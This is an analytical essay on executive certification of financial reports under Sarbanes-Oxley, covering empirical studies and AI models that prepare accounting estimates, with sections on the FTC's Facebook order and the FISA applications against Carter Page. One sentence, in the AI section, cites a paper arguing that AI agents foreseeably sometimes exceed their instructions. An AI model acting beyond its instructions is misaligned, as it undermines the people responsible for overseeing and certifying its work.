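Westland (2018), in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, used data breaches, which come to light separately from a company's accounts, to compare managers' statements under Section 302 with audited reports under Section 404. He matched control reports from about 3,400 listed companies with 213 publicly reported breaches at 184 of them, beginning in 2005. In his statistical model, breaches were about 3 percent less frequent when managers had stated that their controls were effective, and about 8.5 percent more frequent after an adverse Section 404 report. He concluded that the audited reports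 were roughly three times as informative. He also found that managers and auditors often disagreed, and that auditors were more likely to discover a material weakness and explain to managers why it mattered.

The results varied by type of breach. Companies had an adverse Section 404 report in every case of payment-card fraud and in about a third of breaches by insiders. In cases of lost or stolen laptops, the controls had been declared effective 88 percent of the time. The payment-card result rests on 12 cases at most. Industry estimates also suggest that only 3 to 30 percent of breaches become public, and companies that keep their breaches secret may be less candid about their controls too. A stolen laptop is also weak evidence about whether a company records revenue in the right quarter. The study is better evidence that outside auditors add information than that either kind of report can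 predict trouble.

Jean Bédard and Lynford Graham reached a similar conclusion more directly in 2011. They examined control deficiencies that companies had not yet fixed and found that auditors had detected about three quarters of them. Managers might later have found some of these themselves, but a chief executive whose company has no auditor's attestation is probably certifying controls with more defects than she knows about.

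Cunningham disagrees, arguing that officers, not auditors, are usually the ones who falsify accounts, so a personal duty on officers should do more good. He wants regulators to give certificates and board oversight more weight than audits of controls. He cites a 2023 study by Ujkan Bajra and colleagues, who found that financial statements improved with compliance with Section 302 but not with Section 404. That result needs caution because companies choose how thoroughly to comply. A well-run company is likely to take its certificates seriously and also to keep accurate accounts, even if neither causes the other.

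Investors' behaviour gives him some support. Messod Beneish, Mary Billings and Leslie Hodder found in 2008 that share prices fell when companies disclosed weaknesses under Section 302, without an audit, but not when they disclosed them under Section 404. Investors may have had less reason to react to the Section 404 disclosures because cautious auditors reported minor defects as well as serious ones.

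Cunningham is right that an audit of controls does not hold anyone at the company responsible. But an officer who certifies those controls has to learn of their defects from someone, and the evidence suggests that an outside auditor finds many that her own staff miss.

### Share prices and the sworn statements of August 2002

The closest test of the certificate itself is the round of sworn statements that the SEC required just before it. The SEC's order of June 27, 2002 covered 947 large companies, 695 of which had to file by August 14. Griffin (2003), who studied the order with David Lont, reports that 631 met the deadline and 64 did not, although many of the 64 had extensions. By the end of August 15, only 334 of the statements fully met the requirements.

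If investors learn something new from a sworn statement, share prices should move when it appears. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem compared companies that filed their sworn statements on time with those that did not. They found no unusual price movements in either group and called the certification a "nonevent".

Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, gives two reasons to be cautious about this result. Few companies missed the deadline, so only a large effect would have shown up. Many of those that did were already notorious, like Enron and WorldCom, or had recently restated their accounts, so nobody expected them to certify. Investors had also begun to mark down companies with obscure accounts the previous autumn. Griffin adds that the three researchers judged whether a day's price movement was unusual by dividing it by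 an average that included the days they were testing, which makes a real jump look smaller.

Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that share prices rose at bank holding companies whose officers certified early. Banks are hard for outsiders to value because so much depends on whether their borrowers will repay. Investors might therefore learn more from a sworn statement about a bank than from one about a supermarket. But Romano notes that the gain may have been a one-time reaction.

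Griffin and Lont also found an effect, using a measure that ignores whether prices rose or fell. For each company and day, they took the difference between the return on the company's shares and the return on the whole market, dropped the minus sign if there was one, and divided by how much that difference usually varied:

standardised movement = |company's return − market's return| ÷ usual variation

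On a day when the market gains 0.5 percent, a share that gains 2.5 percent and one that loses 1.5 percent both differ from the market by 2 percentage points. If the usual variation is 1 point, both movements score 2.

They compared these scores with the same companies' scores around similar dates in earlier years. Movements were larger than normal when the SEC issued its order, when Congress passed the Act, and when companies filed their first certificates. Investors evidently paid attention, but the measure cannot show whether they were pleased. Griffin thought investors were unsure how much certification would cost, especially at smaller companies. He warned the SEC that if the uncertainty lasted, companies might find it more expensive to raise money.

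All of these studies measure how investors reacted to the statements, not whether the statements were true. Scrushy submitted his sworn statement for HealthSouth on time, so any investor reassured by that would have been badly misled. Romano points out more generally that price studies cannot show whether having to certify leads executives to run their companies more honestly. That would take years of data on how companies behaved.

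The effect of certification is also hard to isolate in data covering several years, because much else changed in the summer of 2002. WorldCom disclosed its false accounts two days before the SEC's order and filed for bankruptcy on July 21. The S&P 500 hit a low on July 23, having lost more than a third of its value in a year. Congress passed the Act on July 25. Besides certificates, it introduced a new regulator for auditors, stricter rules for audit committees, limits on the consulting work auditors could do for their clients, and a ban on most company loans to executives. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited both Enron and WorldCom, was collapsing. If companies kept better accounts in 2004 than in 2001, any of these changes might have been the reason, or executives might have been frightened by what happened to Enron.

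Researchers usually separate a law's effect from other changes by finding a similar group that the law did not affect. No such group exists for certification, because the SEC required it of every public company at almost the same time.

Section 404 lets researchers compare companies that had to produce control reports with companies that did not, because small companies were exempt at first. In a 2010 study, Peter Iliev compared companies just above the size limit with otherwise similar companies just below it. He looked at accruals, the part of a company's profit that it has not yet received or paid in cash, which managers can inflate by choosing optimistic estimates. Accruals were lower at the companies that had to comply, a sign of more cautious accounting. This is probably the best evidence that any part of the Act changed how companies report, but it concerns only control reports. Nobody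 has been able to make the same comparison for the executives' signatures.

### Does signing make people more honest?

Psychologists have tried to isolate the effect of a signature in experiments, but the best-known study was retracted. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. They reasoned that a signature reminds people of their own standards, and that a reminder at the end of the form comes too late.

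In one of their laboratory tests, about 100 people solved number puzzles and reported their own scores for money. The researchers reported that 37 percent of those who signed at the top overstated their scores, compared with 79 percent of those who signed at the bottom. They also reported that, in a test with more than 13,000 policies at a car insurer, customers who signed at the top declared about 10 percent more miles of driving, although higher mileage could raise their premiums. Some government agencies moved the signature line on their forms as a result.

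In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect. They tried five variations with 4,559 people in total, then repeated the original laboratory test with 1,235. Signing first made no difference in any of these tests. A year later the researchers behind the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. One clue was that the customers' mileages were spread evenly between zero and 50,000, with none higher, whereas real drivers' mileages cluster around ordinary distances. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021.

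The failed replications are good evidence that moving the signature line does not make people more honest. They are weaker evidence about signing in general, because the main comparison was between two groups that both signed. Participants also risked nothing by claiming a few extra dollars for puzzles, whereas a chief executive's lawyers remind her that she could go to prison. If a certificate changes her behaviour, the cause is more likely to be the penalty or the questions she has to ask before signing than the signature itself. Vance's mixed results on sub-certification also suggest that the effect depends on the circumstances.

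### What compliance costs

Most of the expense comes from the controls, which the SEC's estimate of five hours per report left out. Cunningham reports that in the early years, compliance with the Act cost larger companies $7.3 million on average and smaller ones $1.5 million. In a more recent survey by the accounting firm KPMG, companies had average annual budgets of $1.6 million and spent 11,800 hours, about a year's work for six full-time employees.

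Compliance costs rise much more slowly than company size. Companies with more than $10 billion of publicly held shares spend about $2 million a year, while those with less than $1 billion spend about $1 million. A 2025 Government Accountability Office report also found that larger companies paid more but the burden was heavier for smaller ones. Cunningham adds that some companies have changed how they raise money to stay below the threshold for the auditor's attestation, and that more than 200 left the public markets between 2003 and 2008 citing its cost.

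No one has worked out how much of this cost is due to the certificate. An officer who certifies that she has evaluated her company's controls needs much of the testing that Section 404 requires, and a sensible company would pay for some of it even without the law. Keeping the certificate but cutting the testing to save money would therefore probably make the certificate less reliable.

### Where the critics and defenders agree

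Romano, one of the Act's harshest critics, argues that Congress passed its rules on corporate governance in a panic, without looking at research that suggested they would not help investors. Because studies of how certification affected share prices conflict, she proposes making it optional. Banks and other companies that are hard to value could then certify if they thought investors would reward them. Investors might learn more from a certification that a company could have withheld, but a dishonest executive would have a strong reason to volunteer one.

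In 2014, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed over 120 papers on the Act. They concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved since 2002 and that the cost of compliance had fallen. But they found only weak evidence that the Act caused the improvement, and could not say whether its benefits exceeded its costs.

Cunningham doubts that there was much improvement, because restatements are still common and the 479 in 2024 were a quarter more than in 2020. But the record may be better than he thinks. By his own figures, restatements have fallen by 73 percent from their 2006 peak of 1,788, while the number of public companies has fallen by less than 40 percent since the Act. The count is also a poor measure, since it goes up both when companies make more mistakes and when they get better at finding old ones. Better detection may explain the 2006 peak.

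Romano would let companies opt out of certification, Cunningham would rely on it more and on auditors less, and the Steinbergs would have the SEC enforce it properly. The evidence gives them less to disagree about. Most companies that later corrected their accounts had not warned investors that their controls were weak, and the SEC seldom treats a false certificate as an offence in its own right. Compliance is most burdensome for small companies. It is still unknown whether signing has made executives more honest, and even those who want the signature to count for more do not rely on it alone. The Steinbergs expect better reports if the SEC punishes careless signers, and Cunningham would still have an auditor examine the accounts.

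## When AI systems prepare what the executive signs

Most research on certification covers years when employees prepared the accounts with software that followed fixed rules. Companies now give some of that work to AI models. O'Bannon (2026), in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance*, reports that their use of AI extends to the estimates and judgments that outside auditors review.

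Suppose the retail chain uses a language model to sort 60,000 bills from suppliers each quarter into repairs, which reduce profit at once, and improvements, which the chain records as assets. Unlike the chain's conventional programs, a language model may classify the same charge differently on a second run or if the supplier words the bill differently. An auditor therefore has to sample its answers. If she checks 300 random bills and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent, or 600 misfiled bills a quarter, because a model with that rate would pass such a test about one time in 20.

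The reasons for an AI system's mistake can also be hard to recover. A manager can ask an accountant why she recorded a new roof as a repair. A model will produce an explanation too, but that explanation is newly generated text that may not describe what led to the original answer.

The same change affects sub-certification. If a model matches the bank records or reviews late sales, no employee can state from first-hand knowledge that she did the work. The employee who certifies it may not know that a model was involved. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) warns of "invisible AI" inside everyday accounting software, and of employees who use AI tools without approval.

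### A model that sets the allowance for unpaid invoices

The chain also sells refrigerators to landlords and builders, who pay by invoice. On March 31 they owe it $200 million, and some of them will never pay. Accounting rules require the chain to estimate this loss and set aside an allowance for it. The allowance reduces profit, so a low estimate makes the quarter look better. Until last year the credit manager used a simple table (all the figures in this example are invented):

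| Invoices | Amount owed | Expected loss | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet due | $150 million | 1% | $1.5 million |
| Up to 60 days late | $40 million | 5% | $2.0 million |
| More than 60 days late | $10 million | 40% | $4.0 million |
| Total | $200 million | | $7.5 million |

This year a model reads each customer's payment history, emails and press coverage, and estimates the chance that each invoice will go unpaid. A $50,000 invoice with a 4 percent chance adds $2,000 to the allowance. The allowance totals $5 million, so pre-tax profit is $2.5 million higher than under the old table. The finance chief has to decide whether she has grounds to sign the certification.

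She can start with the inputs. Her staff can compare the invoices the model read with the ledger, trace a sample to delivery records, and ask some customers to confirm what they owe. These checks would catch a broken data feed, which tests of the model alone could miss.

Next she can measure the model's error on past data. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) recommends comparing forecasts with what later happened. Her staff could give the model the invoices that customers owed a year ago, with only the information available then. If it predicts a loss of $5.2 million and customers failed to pay $5.5 million, its forecast was about 5 percent too low. But the model may look more accurate than it is if its training data included news of which builders later went bankrupt. A test on a good year also gives little indication of how the model would do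 in a recession.

Errors in a forecast can also take months to show up. The finance chief who signs in early May may not learn until autumn which of the March invoices went unpaid. In one of COSO's examples, a company retrains a forecasting model or returns to an earlier version when its error exceeds a set limit for two periods in a row. If those periods are quarters, the officers could certify two reports that relied on bad forecasts before the company corrects the model.

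She can find out how much the answer varies by running the same invoices 20 times. A range of $4.9 million to $5.1 million would hardly matter, while a range of $4 million to $7 million would make any single run useless.

The override log records where employees replaced the model's estimates with their own. If 110 of 120 overrides lowered the allowance, the model may overestimate the risk that those customers won't pay, or someone may be trying to raise the quarter's reported profit. If there are no overrides, the model may be very accurate, or nobody may be reviewing its output. COSO advises companies not to let the same people configure a model and approve its results.

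Finally, the version log might show that the supplier updated the model on March 20. If the old version gives $6.1 million for the same invoices, $1.1 million of the fall in the allowance came from the update, not from the customers. The auditor also can't use the benchmarking shortcut after an update, because it works only for a program that has not changed.

Each test supports different parts of the Section 302 certificate:

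| Test | Statements it supports |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The accounts fairly present the company's condition; the controls bring material information to the officers |
| Past error | The accounts fairly present the company's condition; the officers have evaluated the controls |
| Repeated runs | The officers have evaluated the controls |
| Overrides | The officers have told the auditors and audit committee about control defects and any fraud |
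| Version changes | The report discloses significant changes in internal controls |

Replacing the credit manager's table with a model may itself be a change that the company has to disclose.

None of these tests shows why the model gives one builder a 3 percent chance of not paying and a similar builder 30 percent, or how it will rate a kind of customer that wasn't in its data. To sign the certificate, the finance chief needs grounds for believing the total, though she doesn't have to explain every estimate.

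How much evidence a company must keep depends on whether it relies on AI, which in COSO's terms means using the model's output as part of its evidence that a control works. If it does, it needs to record the prompt, settings and model version, why it chose the sample it tested, and how it resolved exceptions. If the credit manager still makes her own estimate for all the invoices or a sample of them, and documents how it compares with the model's, the company isn't relying on the model and may need less evidence. This is safer but saves less labour.

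The credit manager can no longer sign a statement that she judged the invoices herself, but she can state which tests she ran, what the results were and who approved the update. A sub-certification with those details would give the finance chief more information than the general acknowledgement most companies ask for.

### Does the Act assume that people prepare the accounts?

Several writers argued in 2026 that AI leaves a gap in the chain of people an executive relies on when signing. *When AI Writes the Number, Who Has a Reasonable Basis to Certify* (Sampath, 2026) describes an officer's traditional basis for signing as a series of people who could each explain their judgment. A model cannot testify or defend a number to an auditor. Diana Mugambi, a finance manager at the energy company GE Vernova, adds that some of the judgment is now built into training data and thresholds, often settled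 long before auditors and compliance staff get involved. Those staff then have to answer for decisions they had no power over.

Sampath cites research by WTW, an insurance broker, in support. The research is a short article with no data of its own, *Sarbanes Oxley and the AI governance gap* (Orr, 2026), written by a specialist in directors' and officers' insurance. Orr argues that the Act, passed in 2002, rests on the assumption that people would make the material decisions. He expects officers to face closer scrutiny if they certify controls that depend on AI tools nobody has validated or monitored. WTW sells insurance against the lawsuits he describes, although he wrote that he knew of none yet over AI in financial reporting. Almost all AI-related securities class actions so far have accused companies of exaggerating their use of AI.

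Alex Li gives the most developed version of the argument, listing six places where autonomous AI agents conflict with the Act's assumptions, such as the assumption that someone can identify who operated a control. Li calls the overall result "epistemic opacity in the certification chain". In the earlier version of the paper, Li argued that an officer's assurance weakens because she cannot meaningfully evaluate a process whose logic is neither transparent nor reproducible. In the later version, Li claims only that the assurance may weaken when important reporting work depends on such a process. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since the finance chief in the example learned a good deal about her model without knowing how it reasons.

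The reply to all of these objections is that executives have long certified the output of software they do not understand. The chain's chief executive can't read the code that moves $900 from customers' deposits to revenue. She also can't fully learn why an experienced credit manager distrusts a particular builder, since people's explanations of their own hunches are often unreliable too. The Ninth Circuit's requirement of a "sufficient basis" applies wherever a figure comes from. COSO similarly treats its five components as unchanged by the technology.

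One of Sampath's own examples supports the reply. At a client company, an automated system approved payments that met every threshold, but the payment data was wrong, so the company overpaid some suppliers and underpaid others. Ordinary software can fail in the same way, as the chain's revenue program did with its table of delivery dates.

Testing a language model once is weaker evidence of how it will answer next time than the same test of an ordinary program. How much this matters depends on how often the company can compare the model's judgments with what happened. Thousands of customers pay or fail to pay every year, so a model's good record on unpaid invoices may give the finance chief better grounds for signing than the credit manager's word did. But the company may have to judge only once whether it will lose a big lawsuit or whether a half-empty factory has lost its value. With few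 past cases to check such judgments against, she relied largely on being able to question the person who made them. She loses that when a model makes the judgment, so she would be wise to have someone make an independent estimate.

COSO also suggests comparing the answers of several independent models, but models trained on much of the same text may make the same errors.

An officer is unlikely to succeed by arguing that nobody could have predicted what the model did. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that published incidents have made it foreseeable that AI agents will sometimes exceed their instructions, so a company that deploys one cannot use its unpredictability as a defence. They draw mainly on the law of negligence, much of it Australian, and an American court applying Rule 13a-14 might reason differently.

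### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Anita Doutt, an SEC accountant, named risk assessments and the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps as key safeguards for companies using AI in financial reporting, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). A language model's steps are hard to retrace, but a company can record the model's inputs, outputs and version.

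A year later a deputy chief accountant, Michal Dusza, said the technology was changing too fast for detailed rules. Soyoung Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* reports that he promised nothing but expected the staff to issue reminders. He was concerned about data quality and about AI in services that companies buy from outside suppliers, and asked, "Does management even have the right handle on what these systems are?"

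The reminders came in a December 3, 2026, statement that Targeted News Service lists as *Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting*. "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI. President Trump has been trying to rename the technology and said the SEC planned to make the term mandatory, according to *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of 'Super Intelligence' Term* (Bramwell, 2026).

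According to 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, chief accountant Kurt Hohl wrote that management remains responsible for the accounts and controls and cannot pass that responsibility to a technology supplier. Companies should have people check more of a system's output until they have established that it is reliable. After that, they may stop checking every output as it appears but must keep human oversight. Hohl described over-reliance on AI as a failure of human accountability. He did not set an acceptable error rate, so the finance chief still has to decide how much testing is enough.

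The PCAOB has moved more slowly. Board member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that the board had fallen behind on technology and that audit firms needed clear guidance on validating and documenting AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The board got new leadership early in 2026 and asked for public comments on its agenda, and dozens of commenters put AI near the top, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). But CalCPA, the California accountants' society, says older standards still largely govern the use of AI in audits.

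In its October guide, the American Institute of CPAs, a professional association, advises auditors to find out early in an audit how much the company depends on AI, including indirectly through departments outside accounting (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

### Copying the certificate for technology companies

Regulators have also tried to use the certificate outside finance. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for violating an earlier privacy order. The new order requires Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the company's compliance officers to certify every quarter that its privacy programme meets the order's terms, and every year that the company complies with the order as a whole. The FTC said a false certificate would expose them to civil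 and criminal penalties. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not hold Zuckerberg responsible for the earlier violations.

The order took effect in April 2020. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied, and proposed a ban on making money from the data of users under 18. It cited an independent assessor who had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The FTC did not accuse Zuckerberg of certifying falsely. Federal judges refused Meta's requests to halt the proceeding in 2023 and 2024. The case fits the evidence on control reports, since the FTC drew on an outsider's findings about a programme whose effectiveness the chief executive had to certify.

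NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, listed ideas drawn from public comments. One was to make public companies that develop or use AI assess their internal controls over AI risk every year and have outside auditors attest to the assessment. This would copy Section 404, without the personal certificate of Section 302. Another idea was an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. PwC, an accounting firm that could expect to win some of the new audit work, was one of the commenters who recommended financial reporting as a model.

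Auditors of AI risk would also need an agreed standard to audit against. Accountants have detailed rules for when the sale of a refrigerator counts as revenue, but the NTIA acknowledged that AI audits can take many forms and answer different questions. It therefore relayed a suggestion that auditors disclose their methods and terms of engagement.

The NTIA had no power to impose any of this, and the Biden administration left office ten months later without requiring it. The SEC's 2026 statement covers only the use of AI in preparing accounts. The chief executive of a listed AI developer certifies its revenue every quarter, but Section 302 covers the dangers of the company's models only where they matter to investors.

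## Secret surveillance applications: senior officials certifying facts gathered by others

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires several officials to sign an application when the FBI wants to tap the phone of an American it suspects of working for a foreign government. They sign for one named target before the surveillance begins, whereas a chief executive certifies a quarter that has already ended. A special court created by the act rules on the applications. It meets in secret and hears only the government. Suspects in ordinary criminal cases can sometimes challenge a wiretap afterwards, but FISA targets have generally had no such chance. Because nobody with an interest in finding a mistake reads the application, the judge depends heavily on the people who prepared and signed it.

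### How an application moves up

The FBI case agent, who runs the investigation, starts by setting out the facts on a request form. Supervisors and lawyers at several levels of the FBI approve the form, and a lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division turns it into an application. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes who then takes formal responsibility:

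- An FBI agent swears that the facts are true.
- The FBI's director or deputy director certifies that a significant purpose of the surveillance is to obtain foreign intelligence, and that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain it.
- The Attorney General, the deputy attorney general or the head of the National Security Division approves the application.
- A judge decides whether the facts give probable cause to believe that the target is an agent of a foreign power. If they do, the judge can allow surveillance of an American for up to 90 days, and the government can apply to renew it.

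The director's certificate is mainly about the purpose of the surveillance, so it can be true even if the application gets the facts wrong. Until July 2021, the agent who swore to the facts was usually a program manager at headquarters who had no detailed knowledge of the case and relied on the field office, much as a chief executive relies on division heads.

### The Woods file

In November 2000 the court complained about errors in 75 FBI applications. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods procedures, named after the FBI lawyer who drafted them. The case agent has to assemble a file with a document supporting every factual statement in the application. To support a statement that the target flew to Moscow in July, the file might hold the airline's record of the flight. If an informant is described as reliable, the case agent has to confirm this with the agent who handles that informant.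 For a renewal, the case agent has to verify all the old facts again.

The case agent and a supervisor then sign a form affirming that they have reviewed each statement and that the file supports it. FBI policy requires applications to be "scrupulously accurate".

The form works like a company's sub-certification, except that the case agent has to produce evidence for each sentence instead of signing the usual general acknowledgement. The supervisor's review is closer to corporate practice. FBI policy did not prescribe how supervisors should carry out or record it, and when the inspector general's staff later went through the files, they generally found no trace of it except the signature.

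### The Carter Page applications

Between October 2016 and June 2017, the Justice Department filed four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. The court granted all four, which allowed about 11 months of surveillance. Michael Horowitz, the department's inspector general, later reviewed the case, and his staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. His office's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) identified seven significant errors and omissions in the first application and a total of 17 by the last.

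The applications' claim that Page was coordinating with Russia on the election relied entirely on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. A research firm had hired Steele to look into Trump's ties to Russia, and he got his information from a main source who had gathered it from others.

The Woods procedures should have caught some of the 17 problems. The applications stated that Steele's earlier work for the FBI had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The procedures required the team to ask the agent who handled Steele about this description, but nobody did. The agent said he would not have approved it, because most of the earlier work was uncorroborated and none of it had been used in a criminal case.

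Many of the other problems were omissions:

- Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013. He had told that agency about his dealings with a Russian intelligence officer, which the applications cited as evidence against him.
- An FBI informant recorded Page making remarks that seemed incriminating and also denying that he had met two Russians named in Steele's reports. The first application included the remarks but not the denial.
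- In January 2017 Steele's main source contradicted key parts of his reports. The last two applications told the court only that the FBI had interviewed this person and found him or her "truthful and cooperative", which made it sound as if the source had backed Steele up.

A larger number of senior officials than usual read the first application before it went to court. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no evidence that the Justice Department officials who approved it knew about its defects. The extra readers added little protection against omissions because they all worked from the same text. Officers who approve a military target from a prepared folder have the same limitation.

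### Three questions about the evidence

Some reviewers did ask about things not in the text of the applications. Stuart Evans, a senior lawyer in the National Security Division, kept asking whether Steele's work had political backing. Because of his questions, officials told the court in a footnote to the first application that the person who hired Steele was probably looking for material to discredit Trump's campaign.

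The lawyer who drafted that application asked the case agent whether Page had a relationship with the other agency. The agent answered that the relationship was "dated" and "outside scope". But the FBI had received information a month earlier showing that it lasted until 2013 and overlapped with events described in the application.

The question came up again in June 2017, when the supervisory agent who was due to swear to the last application wanted a definite answer before he signed. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, wrote to the other agency. Its liaison officer replied that, as far as the officer recalled, Page had or used to have a relationship with the agency, and referred Clinesmith to the earlier information. Clinesmith inserted the words "not a source" into this email and sent it to the agent, who relied on it and signed. Clinesmith had also sent the unaltered email to the Justice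 Department lawyer, who replied that the matter needed no further action.

The agent had asked the right question and waited for a written answer, which would probably count as a "sufficient basis" under the Ninth Circuit's standard for corporate officers. If he made a mistake, it was getting the answer through a colleague instead of directly from the other agency.

### What the deputy attorney general knew

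Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, approved the last application on June 29, 2017. Three years later he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he would not have signed it if he had known what Horowitz later found. In his *Written Statement of Rod J. Rosenstein* (2020), he listed the people who had worked on each application before him and added that the FBI was supposed to verify every fact.

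Senators asked Rod Rosenstein whether he had read the Carter Page FISA application. He first answered yes, then said, "Not sure I read every page", according to the Washington Examiner's *Rod Rosenstein ‘not sure’ if he read full Carter Page FISA warrant* (2020). He described his responsibility as "a duty to make sure it had been verified". Senator Josh Hawley replied that Rosenstein had neither rubber-stamped the application nor read it.

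That criticism is fair, since Rosenstein had received the application in advance and knew that the case was unusually sensitive. But reading the whole application would not have told him about Page's work for the other agency or what Steele's source had said, because it included neither. He would have been more likely to learn of both if he had asked the agents what they knew that weakened their case. Horowitz (2019), in *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*, recommended putting that question on the FBI's request form.

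Brian Hutchison of RTI Surgical could not use reliance on his advisers as an excuse, because he had kept the facts from them. In the Page case, the subordinates had facts that the senior official lacked. A signer in Rosenstein's position has a much better excuse, but accepting it leaves no senior official to blame for a bad application.

### The audit of 29 other applications

Horowitz then looked into whether the Page case was an exception. His staff visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 applications from the 3,399 that the FBI had made to monitor or search Americans between October 2014 and September 2019. The sample was not random, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate for all 3,399.

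In March 2020, the auditors reported that the FBI could not find the original Woods files for four of the 29 applications and did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. The auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all 25 applications whose files they could check, an average of about 20 per application.

The FBI and the Justice Department reviewed the applications again and resolved some of these issues. They reported 209 errors to the court, in 27 of the 29 applications. In another 209 places, the Woods file lacked adequate support, but the FBI found it elsewhere. The FBI also searched for the files behind more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020. At least 183 of those files, or under 3 percent, were missing or incomplete. The FBI told the court that it had accounted for every file but did not say how many it had reconstructed.

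The FBI replied that few of the errors mattered. In the first 14 applications it reviewed, it counted about 2,651 factual statements, of which 64 had errors and only one error was material. For all 29 applications, the department eventually judged four of the 209 errors material, meaning that they could have influenced the court's decision on probable cause. It concluded that none had actually undermined a decision. It classified the other 205 as follows:

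| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the source document | 93 | The application has the target returning from a country under suspicion; the document names one on another continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | The application dates a review of records to November 2015; the document dates it to July |
| Typing error | 38 | "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
| No support found anywhere | 17 | The application attributes a source's information to the target's relative; the document does not |
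| Wrong source named | 15 | The application credits a search of social media; the information came from an informant |

The FBI had a point, since 80 of the 205 were typing errors or wrong dates. But the first 14 applications averaged about 190 statements each, so even an error rate of 2.4 percent meant an average of four or five errors per application. The four material errors were spread over three of the 29 applications, or about one in ten. The office that judged materiality had also drafted and filed the applications, and it classed the trip to the wrong continent as immaterial. Horowitz's staff did not judge materiality themselves, but they criticised the FBI for public statements that seemed to tolerate error.

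### Why the file misses omissions

Auditors look for delivery records that match the sales in the ledger to check that those sales took place, and they look in the ledger for the sales shown in delivery records to check that none are missing. The Woods procedures include only the first kind of check, from the application to the documents.

Suppose an agent writes 190 accurate statements and leaves out five facts that suggest the target is innocent. A perfect Woods review would approve all 190 statements and miss the five facts, because no sentence in the application refers to them. The review can catch an omission only if the missing information is in a document the agent has put in the file. One of the four material errors was an omission of this kind. The application reported that a target had expressed support for an organisation, but the supporting evidence showed that the target had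 done so to provoke the police.

The procedures also do little to check hearsay. When a statement comes from an informant, the file has to show that the informant said it, but not that it is true. A file containing Steele's reports could therefore fully support an accurate summary of them, even if everything in the reports was false.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General also checked the facts stated in the 29 applications but did not look for omitted ones, so its audit cannot show how common omissions, the worst kind of error in the Page applications, were. Finding omissions requires reading the case file, which takes much longer. The National Security Division began checking for omissions in a sample of applications in May 2020.

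Even a reader with the whole case file has to recognise which facts matter. Some agents in the Page case told Horowitz's staff that they had not realised the facts they left out were relevant. People who have spent months building a case find it hard to notice what weakens it. The Woods form required signatures only from the case agent, the supervisor and, for some facts, headquarters. The audit recommended that the FBI consider having someone independent verify the file.

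### Who was punished

Clinesmith pleaded guilty in August 2020 to making a false statement and received 12 months' probation. As with most of the finance chiefs convicted of false certification, prosecutors could show that he had falsified a record himself. Horowitz found no evidence of intentional misconduct by the case agents, but he found their explanations unsatisfactory. He referred everyone involved, including senior officials, to the FBI for performance review. None of the senior officials who certified or approved the applications was convicted over them.

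In early 2020 the Justice Department concluded that the last two surveillance orders were invalid. The government paid Page $1.25 million in April 2026 to settle his claims against it (CBS News, *Supreme Court declines ex-Trump campaign aide Carter Page's effort to revive lawsuit*). *Supreme Court Rejects Page's Wiretapping Lawsuit Against Comey* (Funk, 2026) reports that the Court refused in June to revive his suit against former FBI officials. Taxpayers therefore paid for the errors, whereas Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can make an executive repay a bonus even if someone else was at fault.

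### The 2024 accuracy rules

In July 2021 the FBI made field case agents the main people who swear to applications. This moved the oath from someone who relied on the Woods form to someone who knows the case. The U.S. Congress, in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), then turned to omissions. Among other things, the statute requires that:

- the person applying certifies that, to the best of his or her knowledge, the government's lawyers have received all information that might reasonably call the application into question;
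- the application itself includes any information known to that person that might help the target's case, unless it merely repeats other material;
- the Attorney General issues procedures for reviewing case files, to make sure that applications are complete as well as accurate;
- lawyers chosen by the court review applications aimed at Americans and give the judge a written analysis of their weaknesses;
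- the same judge hears renewals where practicable, whereas four different judges ruled on the Page applications.

The words "to the best knowledge" resemble the limit in the Section 302 certificate, but they leave a smaller loophole here because a case agent knows what the investigation has found. The court's lawyers partly make up for the lack of an opposing party, but they may still struggle to spot omissions because the provision that creates their role does not mention access to the FBI's case file.

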